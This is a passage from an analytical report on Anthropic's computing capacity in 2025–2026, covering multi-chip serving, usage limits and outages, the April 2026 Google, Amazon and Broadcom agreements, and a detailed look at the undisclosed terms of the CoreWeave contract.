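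Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip mainly made the faults harder to diagnose, and it adds to the testing that every change requires. It does not explain all of the faults, because requests can go to the wrong pool even when every pool has the same chips, and a company that used only TPUs could have run into the same compiler bug. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic, called serving a model on three platforms with strict equivalence "a whole other level" of difficulty, and wondered whether the flexibility was worth it.

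Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, said the company had already faced capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August 2025. Those problems affected whether users got an answer at all, whereas the three bugs made answers worse.

### The complaints of spring 2026

Users complained again in 2026, reporting for about six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had deteriorated. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, and said it had resolved them all by 20 April. The Claude API was unaffected, so this was not another fault in running the model on a particular chip.

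The complaints nevertheless followed a similar pattern. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so people described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Mixed reports like these are therefore weak evidence of a hardware problem. Anthropic also said it could immediately confirm that its inference systems were working properly, a check that had taken weeks in 2025. The new monitoring may have helped, but the company's statement is the only evidence that it did.

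### The orchestration layer

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus presents its ability to move work between chips as a strength. It describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to chips across its cloud suppliers. By then those chips included AMD's GPUs as well as Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Forlini reports that Anthropic invested heavily for years to build the layer and credits it with keeping costs down.

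Anthropic treats the computing power from its various partners as a single pool and assigns work based on price, performance and other factors, according to ifeng Tech's (2026) Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. The company uses all four kinds of chip both to train and to serve Claude. Neither account explains which tasks go to which chips, or how much money the system saves.

For example, suppose Anthropic has a million requests with long documents and a million short chat messages. Chip X is fast at both, while chip Y is cheap but slow with long documents.

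| | Long documents, cost per 1,000 requests | Short messages, cost per 1,000 requests | Total for a million of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on chip X | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7,000 |
| Everything on chip Y | $10.00 | $1.25 | $11,250 |
| Documents on X, messages on Y | $5.00 | $1.25 | $6,250 |

Dividing the work saves about 11% compared with using only chip X. The saving depends on each chip being better value for a different task. If chip X were cheaper for both tasks, the only reason to use chip Y would be a shortage of chip X.

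Prices can also differ for the same chip. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026), a paper on pooling cheaper accelerators, cites an October 2026 price of $4.59 an hour for an Nvidia H200 GPU. The "spot" price, for spare capacity that the supplier can take back, was $2.29. Work that can stop and restart, such as grading a batch of answers overnight, could use spot capacity.

Anthropic's minimum commitments limit this sort of shopping around, and the software often has to find the best use for chips that Anthropic is paying for anyway. That is still valuable, but the benefit would be more computing from the same contracts rather than a smaller bill.

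Researchers have measured savings from mixed hardware only in much simpler settings. *Cost-Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference via Cross-Tier GPU Heterogeneity* (2026) describes HeteroServe, a system for models that answer questions about images. It separates processing the image from writing the answer, so that cheap and expensive GPUs can each do part of the job. Splitting the work at that point reduces the data that the GPUs have to pass between them. A cost model predicts savings of about 31%. The experiments used two to four Nvidia GPUs, a mix of data-centre cards at about $16,000 each and consumer cards at about $3,000, and compared HeteroServe with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

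This makes a saving of tens of per cent plausible for some tasks, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic. One of the test models had only 7 billion parameters in its language component, and all the GPUs came from Nvidia, so the researchers didn't have to keep several sets of software consistent. They also counted the purchase price of the hardware, while Anthropic mostly rents. HeteroServe divides a single request between neighbouring GPUs, which would be slow and awkward between a TPU in one company's data centre and a GPU in another's. Anthropic probably benefits more from assigning whole requests or projects to particular chips. *Coral* (2026) covers serving several models on a mix of cloud GPUs, which is closer to Anthropic's situation but still limited to GPUs.

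Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Business Insider that switching between chips remains difficult, particularly for training, and that only the largest AI companies can afford the work. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson thought switching might not be worthwhile for smaller companies.

The difference matters because less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion in computing costs for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A 31% saving on that part would be less than $1 billion, roughly a tenth of the total. Anthropic could save more if the orchestration layer also made its research cheaper, and some research, such as small experiments and the answer-writing stage of reinforcement learning, should be fairly easy to move. To estimate the saving, an outsider would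 need to know what the same work costs on each chip and how much of it Anthropic moves.

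## January to April 2026: demand outgrows capacity, and the Google and Amazon contracts expand

Most of the capacity Anthropic arranged in late 2025 was due to open in 2026 or later, but demand for Claude rose steeply from the first weeks of the year. By early April the company's run-rate revenue had more than tripled, and it had begun limiting how much subscribers could use Claude.

### Revenue more than triples

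Anthropic published three of the four figures below. The one for March comes from AlgeriaTech's *The Fastest Revenue Ramp in AI History* (2026).

| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | More than $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter was $4.8 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. This is roughly in line with the run-rate figures, since a run-rate that climbed steadily from $9 billion to $30 billion would average $19.5 billion, or about $4.9 billion a quarter.

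Demand grew among both businesses and consumers. In its February funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported more than 500 customers each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, and by 6 April it had more than 1,000. Consumer growth picked up during a dispute with the US Defense Department, which declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Claude app then topped Apple's App Store for several days. In early March, Anthropic said its free users had increased by more than 60% since January and its paid subscribers had more than doubled since October, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Carrier Management (2026).

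Claude Code's run-rate revenue was over $2.5 billion in February, more than double its level at the start of the year. It made up about 18% of Anthropic's total run-rate revenue and at least a quarter of the growth in that total since the start of the year. Its number of weekly users had also doubled in six weeks.

### Why agents use so much more computing than chat

Claude Code is an agent, a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps with little or no human help. A person using a chatbot reads each answer and thinks before typing again, while an agent starts its next step immediately and can run all night. To keep track of the work, the software sends the model the instructions, the opened files and the results so far at every step, so the model has to process more text as the job goes on.

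The example below uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written, as given in The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). In the example, an agent starts with 10,000 tokens, takes 50 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens after each step.

| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat question | 2,000 | 500 | $0.01 |
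| One agent task, reading everything afresh at each step | 2,950,000 | 25,000 | $9.23 |
| The same task, if rereading costs a tenth as much | 2,950,000 | 25,000 | $1.55 |

The last row accounts for caching, in which the chips reuse their earlier work on a text instead of repeating it. Even with caching, the task costs over a hundred times as much as the chat question.

This was a problem for Anthropic because many individuals pay a fixed monthly price, up to $200 for the largest plan. The Next Web estimated that an agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. Those must be extreme cases, because at the article's typical $0.50 to $2 per task, an agent would need to do at least 500 tasks a day to reach $1,000. But even 20 tasks a day at $1 each would come to $600 a month.

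### Limits, peak hours and outages

The first complaints of the year are weak evidence of a shortage. Anthropic had doubled individual subscribers' limits from 25 to 31 December as a holiday bonus, and in early January developers complained that they were reaching their limits much faster than before. Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits* reports that Anthropic said it hadn't tightened the limits and that people were noticing the end of the bonus. The bonus suggests that the company had spare chips in a week when many offices were closed.

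On 2 March, Claude's website and apps failed for several hours. Most of the users who reported problems couldn't log in. Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC and a fix at 15:25, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026). The company said it was experiencing "unprecedented demand" but did not say that demand caused the outage. Claude went down again the next day, according to Business Today (2026).

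Anthropic then tried to move usage to quieter times of day. Claude's subscription plans give each user a five-hour allowance and a weekly one. From 13 to 28 March, the company doubled the five-hour allowance outside the weekday peak of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, when people are working in both Europe and the eastern United States. On 26 March, it also made Free, Pro and Max users' five-hour allowances run out faster during the peak, but left their weekly allowances unchanged.

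Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, announced the change on X and said it was "to manage growing demand for Claude". TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reported that he expected about 7% of users to reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. Pro subscribers, who pay less, were the most affected. Among subscribers to the largest Max plan, the share was around 2%, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In early April, Lydia Hallie, a product lead at Anthropic, apologised to users who were reaching their limits unexpectedly fast. She blamed the peak-hour limits and the heavy usage from sessions with up to a million tokens of text, PiunikaWeb reported.

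On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, a popular free AI agent made by an outside developer, and said it would extend the rule to other outside tools. People could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid for what they used. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. Anthropic may also have had motives other than capacity. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI in February, and he accused Anthropic of copying features of open-source tools and then locking those tools out. In May, Anthropic allowed outside tools on paid plans again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

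In early March, Anthropic made a less visible change by lowering Claude Code's default "effort" to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Some users and competitors suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse to save capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Cherny said the company was responding to users who thought Claude used too many tokens, and that a spokesperson denied that Anthropic degrades its models to serve demand. Both explanations fit the change, because less reasoning saves tokens for the user and computing for Anthropic.

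### How much of the unreliability came from a shortage of chips

The Claude API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. It was down for about 23 hours in that period, while the 99.99% availability that established cloud providers typically aim for would allow 13 minutes. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, said he preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model but had moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down.

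Ookla, an internet-measurement company, counted days on which users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with a service. Across four AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of them, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. This method probably exaggerates the decline in Claude's reliability, because Ookla compared each day with the service's median over the whole period of about 15 months. An app with many more users at the end of that period will get more reports even if it fails no more often.

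More chips would not have prevented every failure. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 returned unusually many errors on 26 and 27 March, Anthropic traced the problem to a network fault and fixed it by moving the work to healthy machines, according to a copy of its status page in Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026). But spare machines make that kind of repair easier, so a shortage can make such faults last longer. Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability* mentioned the difficulty of running Claude on three kinds of chip, but concluded that the main problem seemed to be demand.

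The peak-hour limits are better evidence of a shortage than the outages, because a company with idle chips has little reason to limit paying customers at particular times of day. Anthropic acknowledged the problem on 20 April, writing that its growth "places an inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and that consumer growth in particular had affected reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours.

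### Why Anthropic didn't have enough

Amodei explained at a developer conference on 6 May that Anthropic had "tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year" but saw 80x, according to VentureBeat. The 80x figure is an annualised rate for the first quarter. Revenue that triples every three months grows 81-fold in a year, while tenfold annual growth means multiplying by about 1.8 each quarter. Starting from a run-rate of $9 billion, Anthropic would have reached about $16 billion by the end of March under its plan, and $27 billion if revenue had tripled.

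In an internal memo that CNBC obtained, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing a "strategic misstep". OpenAI also boasted to its shareholders in April that it expected to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026).

OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic had indeed chosen to be cautious. Tech Brew (2026) paraphrased Amodei's view as being that losing some customers for a while is better than bankrupting the company by overestimating demand. Anthropic would have had to order the capacity for early 2026 well in advance, when nobody could have known that revenue would triple in a quarter. Preparing for a full year of 80-fold growth would have meant buying chips for a business with $720 billion in annual sales. Still, Anthropic could have planned for growth between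 tenfold and 80-fold. OpenAI was short of computing too. It was closing Sora, its video app, partly to free up capacity, and its chief financial officer said she spent much of her time looking for capacity that was available soon.

By spring it was hard to cover the shortfall by renting more computing capacity. The Decoder reported that renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour on the spot market, up 48% in two months. CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20% late in 2025 and now required smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. J.J. Kardwell, the chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, said the electricity available through 2026 was already committed.

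Research accounted for most of Anthropic's computing costs, as Downing reported, so the company could have given customers more capacity by training less, at the risk of falling behind with its next models. Some of the chips may have been hard to reassign during a training run. The shortage subscribers noticed therefore depended partly on how Anthropic divided its computing between research and customers, which it hasn't explained in any detail.

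### The April agreements

On 6 April, Anthropic announced the agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, and said its run-rate had passed $30 billion. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, called the agreement "our most significant compute commitment to date", but the companies gave no price. In a filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Broadcom said Anthropic would get 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom "as part of the multiple gigawatts". Google Cloud said some of the capacity would come through its own services, so the total may be higher.

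Two weeks later, on 20 April, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud and to secure up to five gigawatts of new capacity. The agreement covers Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations of Trainium. It also includes more inference in Asia and Europe. Anthropic said it was already using over a million Trainium2 chips, more than Amazon had forecast for the end of 2025.

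The $100 billion is most likely the minimum Anthropic will spend, and five gigawatts the maximum capacity it can expect. If $100 billion paid for all five gigawatts, the price would be $2 billion a year per gigawatt, spread evenly over ten years. Fluidstack's lease at River Bend costs about $1.9 billion a year per gigawatt for a data centre without chips. Five gigawatts of working Trainium chips should cost much more, even allowing for the years before all the capacity opens.

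Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately, on top of its earlier $8 billion, and said it might invest up to $20 billion more. The additional investment depends on what Amazon called "certain commercial milestones", which it didn't list. The new investment, at most $25 billion, would cover no more than a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend with Amazon.

Google followed on 24 April with a plan to invest $10 billion in cash, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google Cloud would also provide five gigawatts over five years, with several more possible. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* quotes Bloomberg as saying that this expanded the agreement with Broadcom, so the five gigawatts may include some of the capacity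 announced on 6 April. Adding all the April figures together could therefore overstate the total by several gigawatts.

### Capacity for 2027, customers in 2026

None of this could relieve the shortage immediately. The table shows when the capacity in the main agreements was due. It includes two agreements from 2025 and the CoreWeave agreement, which Anthropic signed between its deals with Broadcom and Amazon.

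| Announced | Supplier | Due in 2026 | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | Google Cloud | Well over 1 GW | Not stated |
| 12 November 2025 | Fluidstack | First sites in Texas and New York; size not stated | More sites |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | None announced | About 3.5 GW through Broadcom, and possibly more through Google Cloud, from 2027 |
| 10 April 2026 | CoreWeave | First capacity later in the year; size not stated | Rest of a multi-year agreement |
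| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Nearly 1 GW by the end of the year, some of it by June | Rest of up to 5 GW |
| 24 April 2026 | Google Cloud | Not stated | 5 GW over five years, which may overlap with the 6 April agreement |

The agreements of 6 and 20 April together covered about 8.5 gigawatts, of which only about one gigawatt was due in 2026. The largest amount of capacity for 2026 came from the TPU expansion that Anthropic had arranged in October 2025, before its revenue tripled.

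Amazon could deliver sooner because part of its offer was more Trainium2 chips, which it already had in service and Anthropic's software already supported. Anthropic expected "meaningful compute in the next three months" from the agreement. Of the four suppliers' April announcements, only Amazon's and CoreWeave's included capacity scheduled for 2026, and only Amazon's gave an amount.

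## The CoreWeave agreement of April 2026

On Friday 10 April 2026, four days after Anthropic announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom, CoreWeave published a short press release about a new contract with Anthropic. CoreWeave did not disclose the price or the amount of capacity. The release included a comment from Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, but none from Anthropic. Intrator added a few details in interviews that day.

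### What CoreWeave announced

CoreWeave called the agreement "multi-year", which doesn't specify its exact length. The company's other contracts give a better idea of its likely length. Chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal told investors in May that contracts for new capacity lasted about five years on average (CoreWeave, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* transcript, 2026).

The agreement would "bring compute online starting later this year", which dates only the first capacity. On the May call, Agrawal said CoreWeave had largely sold out its capacity for 2026. Intrator said the first quarter's commitments as a whole, which included Anthropic's, would mostly contribute to the company's targets for 2027. So Anthropic probably expected a fairly small delivery in 2026 and most of the chips in 2027.

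CoreWeave also described "a phased infrastructure roll-out with the potential to expand over time". In a phased roll-out, the supplier delivers the chips in blocks as it installs them. The words "potential to expand" commit neither company to anything, but CoreWeave's big customers tend to buy more later. OpenAI signed a contract for $11.9 billion in March 2025, then added $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, according to Data Centre Magazine's *How CoreWeave's Major AI Infrastructure Deals Drive Growth*.

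Anthropic would use CoreWeave's platform "to run workloads at production scale". In software, "production" means the live service that customers use, not tests or prototypes. This suggests that Anthropic wanted the capacity for everyday operations rather than to try out a new supplier.

CoreWeave said it was joining Anthropic's "growing ecosystem of infrastructure partners", which made it one of several suppliers. Unlike Amazon, it did not claim to be the main or preferred one. Under the public terms, Anthropic was only renting computers. CoreWeave, unlike the three hyperscalers, announced no plan to sell Claude to its own customers or to invest in Anthropic.

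Intrator told Bloomberg that the agreement was a "multibillion-dollar contract" and that Anthropic would get various generations of Nvidia chips in American data centres. CoreWeave mainly rents out Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell chips, from oldest to newest, and the next generation, Vera Rubin, was about to arrive. SiliconANGLE thought Anthropic might get Vera Rubin chips too, because CoreWeave had just promised some of its first ones to Meta. Intrator didn't say which generations he meant, so it isn't clear how much of Claude's Nvidia software Anthropic would have to retune.

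### Whether Anthropic would train models there

SiliconANGLE concluded from one phrase, "development and deployment", that Anthropic would both train and run Claude on CoreWeave's machines. Deployment clearly means inference. Development could mean training a large new model, but it could equally mean small experiments, adjustments to a finished model, or tests before a release. Only training a large model needs a huge block of connected chips.

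Other parts of the announcement suggest that Anthropic will use the capacity for inference. Intrator said in the release that CoreWeave would work with Anthropic "at the center of where models are put to work". The variety of chips also fits inference better than a big training run, which works best on similar chips. One of the blocks could still be large enough for a big training run. SiliconANGLE reported that CoreWeave gives its largest customers clusters that no other company uses, but neither CoreWeave nor Anthropic has said whether Anthropic has one.

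CoreWeave may not know exactly how Anthropic uses the chips. Intrator said in May that customers switch between training and inference, so CoreWeave estimates the split from how much electricity the machines draw. On that basis, he put inference at well over half of the computing across all customers. He also said that AI companies commonly train on the newest chips, then switch those chips to inference when the next generation arrives. If Anthropic did the same, it could start a five-year contract with training and end it with inference.

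The wording therefore leaves Anthropic free to train models at CoreWeave, but it is weak evidence that it planned to.

### What the companies did not disclose

Most of the terms that would show how much the agreement matters to either company are missing from the public record:

- **Price.** The companies declined to give precise financial terms, so "multibillion" is the only official description.
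- **Length.** Five years is CoreWeave's average for new capacity, not a term that anyone has confirmed for Anthropic.
- **Megawatts and number of chips.** CoreWeave gave no figure for the first phase or for the whole contract.
- **Sites.** CoreWeave had more than 43 data centres in February 2026, and Intrator narrowed the location only to the United States.
- **Minimum commitment.** Almost all of CoreWeave's revenue comes from contracts with one, so Anthropic's probably has one too.
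- **Exit terms.** Nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic can leave early, or what it can do if the capacity arrives late. These terms vary a lot. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX lets either side cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Later filings did not supply the missing details. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 10 November with everything its suppliers and investors had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission that year. The CoreWeave agreement appeared in neither Anthropic's filings nor CoreWeave's, only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation. Each company decides which contracts are important enough to name, so the omission doesn't prove that the agreement is small. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that its size remains an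 open question.

### CoreWeave's position in spring 2026

CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, a company that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners competed for coins by running huge numbers of simple calculations, which GPUs do quickly. In 2019 the company started renting its GPUs to other businesses, according to Readit's *CoreWeave Signs Multi-Year Anthropic Deal* (2026). The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026) reported revenue of $5.13 billion for 2025, and CoreWeave expected to more than double that in 2026.

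Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, or about $3.4 billion. A supplier that relies so heavily on one customer is in trouble if that customer leaves or demands lower prices. Microsoft also builds its own data centres. The Decoder's *Coreweave signs multi-year cloud deal with Anthropic to power Claude* noted that the Anthropic contract would help CoreWeave spread its revenue across more customers.

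But CoreWeave had already signed much larger contracts with other customers. The day before the Anthropic announcement, it announced that Meta would spend another $21 billion on its services, with capacity running until December 2032. Meta had earlier committed $14.2 billion, so its contracts totaled about $35 billion, compared with $22.4 billion for OpenAI's. Meta's total was equal to about a third of CoreWeave's $99.4 billion backlog at the end of March, and Meta was becoming the customer CoreWeave relied on most. Even if Anthropic's contract was worth $6.8 billion, the most widely repeated figure, it would equal only about 7% of the backlog.

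Anthropic helped CoreWeave diversify, but it also belonged to a group that lenders consider risky. Agrawal told investors that AI labs and other young AI companies without an investment-grade credit rating made up less than 30% of the backlog, presenting this as a sign of strength. Such a rating means credit agencies think a borrower is unlikely to default. In March, CoreWeave had raised $8.5 billion at a cost of less than 6% with a loan that it said was the model for financing its investment-grade contracts.

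#### "Nine of the leading ten"

CoreWeave said that nine of the ten leading AI model providers, now including Anthropic, used its platform. It didn't publish the list, but it told CNBC that Elon Musk's xAI was the one missing, according to *CoreWeave Stock Surged Over 13% On Deal With Anthropic* (Ranasinghe, 2026). In May, Intrator rephrased the claim as nine of the ten leaders "outside of China", a qualification that wasn't in the press release. It excludes DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese developers.

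Some of the nine are easy to identify. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have announced contracts, and S&P Global (2025) listed Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the Canadian developer Cohere among CoreWeave's customers. The claim is probably true by CoreWeave's definition, but it counts a customer with a small contract the same as one spending $35 billion. Most of these companies, like Anthropic, also use other suppliers.

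CoreWeave was adapting its business to customers that divide their work between clouds. On the May call, Intrator described a direct connection to Google Cloud and other tools for these customers. CoreWeave also advertises that it doesn't charge customers for moving data out. Such fees can make it expensive to use a second cloud. These features would suit Anthropic, though neither company has said whether Anthropic uses them.

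#### A seller's market

When Anthropic signed the agreement, demand was high enough for CoreWeave to choose its customers. Average prices for four kinds of older Nvidia GPU, including the A100, which went on sale in 2020, rose in the first quarter of 2026, although such prices normally fall as better chips appear. When an analyst asked whether CoreWeave was now allocating capacity rather than selling it, Intrator agreed that "allocate" was probably accurate. He said high demand let the company be thoughtful about which clients to take on.

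The cost of building data centres was rising too, because some components were in short supply. Intrator said CoreWeave includes all equipment costs in each contract's price and generally has its purchase orders ready before it sets that price. It aims for a percentage margin in the mid-20s on each deployment. This pricing protects CoreWeave from most cost increases and passes them on to new customers, so Anthropic probably paid more than it would have for the same chips a year earlier.

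The CoreWeave agreement gave Anthropic a new source of Nvidia chips, but CoreWeave's dependence on Nvidia also limited how far Anthropic was spreading its risk. Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's GPUs and owns some of its shares. Under a $6.3 billion agreement that runs through 2032, Nvidia must also buy capacity that CoreWeave's other customers don't use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Nvidia had also promised in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

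#### The jump in the share price

CoreWeave's shares closed at $102 on 10 April, up 10.87%, while the wider American market fell slightly, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, April 10* (2026). Other reported figures mostly reflect prices at different times of day. Sophia (2026), in *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares rise*, reported a gain of about 4% in early trading, and Ranasinghe reported one of more than 13%.

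Investors clearly liked the news, but the rise is a poor measure of the contract's value because they didn't know its price either. They may have been reacting to the prospect of further orders from a fast-growing company, or still reacting to the Meta contract of the day before.

### Where the $6.8 billion figure came from

Many accounts value the agreement at $6.8 billion, but that figure does not appear in CoreWeave's press release or in Bloomberg's report of the interview with Intrator.

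Enterprise DNA's *CoreWeave Signs $6.8B Deal to Power Anthropic's Claude* (2026) states the $6.8 billion figure as fact and credits CNBC for the story. But Ranasinghe, who drew on CNBC's reporting, wrote that the companies had not disclosed financial terms. AllMind's *CoreWeave stock pops 11% on deal to power Anthropic's Claude*, a summary of a news story, also reports that CoreWeave declined to give the value. Enterprise DNA is unreliable about the hardware too, because it describes the capacity as Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, while Intrator spoke of a variety of chips.

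Tech Jack Solutions was more careful in *CoreWeave Signs Reported $6.8B Deal With Anthropic*, warning that the $6.8 billion figure came from secondary coverage and that it had found no confirmation in any text from the companies.

The figure later appeared in more serious analysis. In July, Cape Fear Advisors described the agreement as "reported at $6.8 billion", citing an article in Forbes and CoreWeave's press release, which contains no price. By November, when Cape Fear compared the filings, it no longer gave a value for the agreement.

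None of these accounts traces the figure to a named person or a document. A journalist may have heard it from somebody who knew the contract, or it may have started as a typing error that turned $66.8 billion into $6.8 billion. The larger number was CoreWeave's latest published backlog at the time, and articles about the agreement often printed it close to Anthropic's name, as *CoreWeave Rockets 12% on Anthropic Deal* (Moadel, 2026) did. No direct evidence supports the typing error, but it would explain why a precise figure appeared without a source.

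*CoreWeave sube rendimiento de préstamo de US$2.6 millones con Anthropic* (2026), the Colombian newspaper La República's version of a Bloomberg story, contains a mistake of this kind. It reports that in July CoreWeave had to offer lenders a higher return on a loan linked to Anthropic, but the headline gives the size of the loan as $2.6 million, evidently instead of $2.6 billion.

That loan gives a rough check on the contract's value, because Anthropic's payments would have to cover the loan plus interest, electricity and rent. If the loan was for the April agreement alone, the agreement should be worth well over $2.6 billion.

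CoreWeave reported the $6.3 billion Nvidia agreement in a regulatory filing in September 2025 but made no such filing about Anthropic, which might mean that Anthropic's contract was smaller. This is a weaker clue because CoreWeave had grown a great deal by April 2026, so a contract of the same size would have mattered less to it, and because Nvidia was one of its shareholders, which can create extra duties to disclose.

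The figure of $6.8 billion is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

### Whether the March backlog included the contract

CoreWeave announced the agreement ten days after the first quarter ended, yet Intrator told investors in May that the company had added Anthropic as a customer "in Q1". He also listed the $21 billion Meta contract among the quarter's orders, although CoreWeave had announced that in April too. Most likely, the customers signed in March and CoreWeave announced the contracts later. If so, CoreWeave's $99.4 billion backlog on 31 March should include Anthropic's contract.

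The published totals don't quite confirm this, because they don't add up:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Backlog on 31 December 2025 | $66.8 billion |
| New commitments in the first quarter | More than $40 billion |
| Revenue earned in the first quarter | $2.1 billion |
| Backlog to expect on 31 March 2026 | More than $104.7 billion |
| Backlog that CoreWeave reported | $99.4 billion |

At least $5.3 billion is missing from CoreWeave's backlog. CoreWeave may have reduced its estimates for older contracts, or it may have left some of the new commitments out until later. The gap is close to the reported value of Anthropic's contract, but that could easily be a coincidence, and CoreWeave didn't publish a breakdown by customer.

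The same totals suggest an upper limit on the price. Of the roughly $40 billion in new commitments, Meta accounted for at least $21 billion and the trading firm Jane Street for $6 billion, leaving about $13 billion. If Anthropic's contract was among these commitments, it can't have been worth much more than that, and it was probably worth less, because that amount also covered Meta's other new orders and several smaller customers. Prices of $4 billion, $6.8 billion and $10 billion would all be consistent with these totals.

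CoreWeave most likely counted the contract in its March backlog, but it has never said so. Adding Anthropic's $6.8 billion to the $99.4 billion backlog would probably count the contract twice.

### An estimate of how much computing Anthropic bought

The calculation below estimates how many megawatts $6.8 billion, the unconfirmed price, would buy at the rates in other contracts.

Anthropic's later contract with the neocloud Nscale makes a useful comparison. It reportedly covers 460 megawatts over six years for about $45 billion, and the technology analyst Nick Patience gives the maximum as $44.6 billion. At $45 billion, the yearly price per megawatt is:

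$45,000 million ÷ (460 MW × 6 years) ≈ $16.3 million

If the CoreWeave contract runs for five years, Anthropic would pay $1.36 billion a year. Dividing that by $16.3 million gives about 83 megawatts.

CoreWeave's forecasts imply a lower price. In May it expected to end 2026 with run-rate revenue of $18 billion to $19 billion and at least 1.7 gigawatts of active power. The midpoint of the revenue range divided by 1.7 gigawatts is about $10.9 million a year per megawatt. An analyst on the same call, Nehal Chokshi of Northland Capital Markets, estimated that a backlog of $100 billion corresponded to about two gigawatts. Over five years, that would be $10 million a year per megawatt.

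The table shows the capacity that $6.8 billion would buy over different terms.

| Price per megawatt per year | Four years | Five years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.3 million (Nscale contract) | 104 MW | 83 MW | 70 MW |
| $10.9 million (CoreWeave's forecast for the end of 2026) | 156 MW | 125 MW | 104 MW |

A longer contract buys fewer megawatts because the same money has to pay for more years.

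The Nscale price is probably closer to what Anthropic would pay for new chips in 2026. CoreWeave's average is lower partly because it includes older chips and contracts from before the recent price rises. It also includes some power that was not yet producing revenue, since CoreWeave needs a month or two to fit out each new data hall. But if Intrator's "variety" of chips includes older ones, the CoreWeave average might be a better guide.

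The SpaceX contract implies a much higher price. Payments of $1.25 billion a month for a little over 300 megawatts come to about $50 million a year per megawatt. At that price, $6.8 billion over five years would buy only 27 megawatts. This comparison is less useful because the payments cover two groups of data centres, and the 300 megawatts may describe only part of them. Customers also pay extra for capacity that is available immediately and that they can cancel within months.

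The estimate depends on several other assumptions:

- The whole price pays for rented accelerators and the services that come with them, with nothing set aside for optional extensions.
- CoreWeave and Nscale measure megawatts in the same way. Power drawn from the grid and power available to the computers can differ by about a third, as they do at River Bend.
- All the capacity is available for the whole term. In a phased roll-out, Anthropic would have less than the estimate at first and more later.

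The price is the weakest assumption. At the Nscale rate, every $1 billion spread over five years buys about 12 megawatts, so a $3 billion contract would provide about 37 megawatts and a $13 billion contract about 160.

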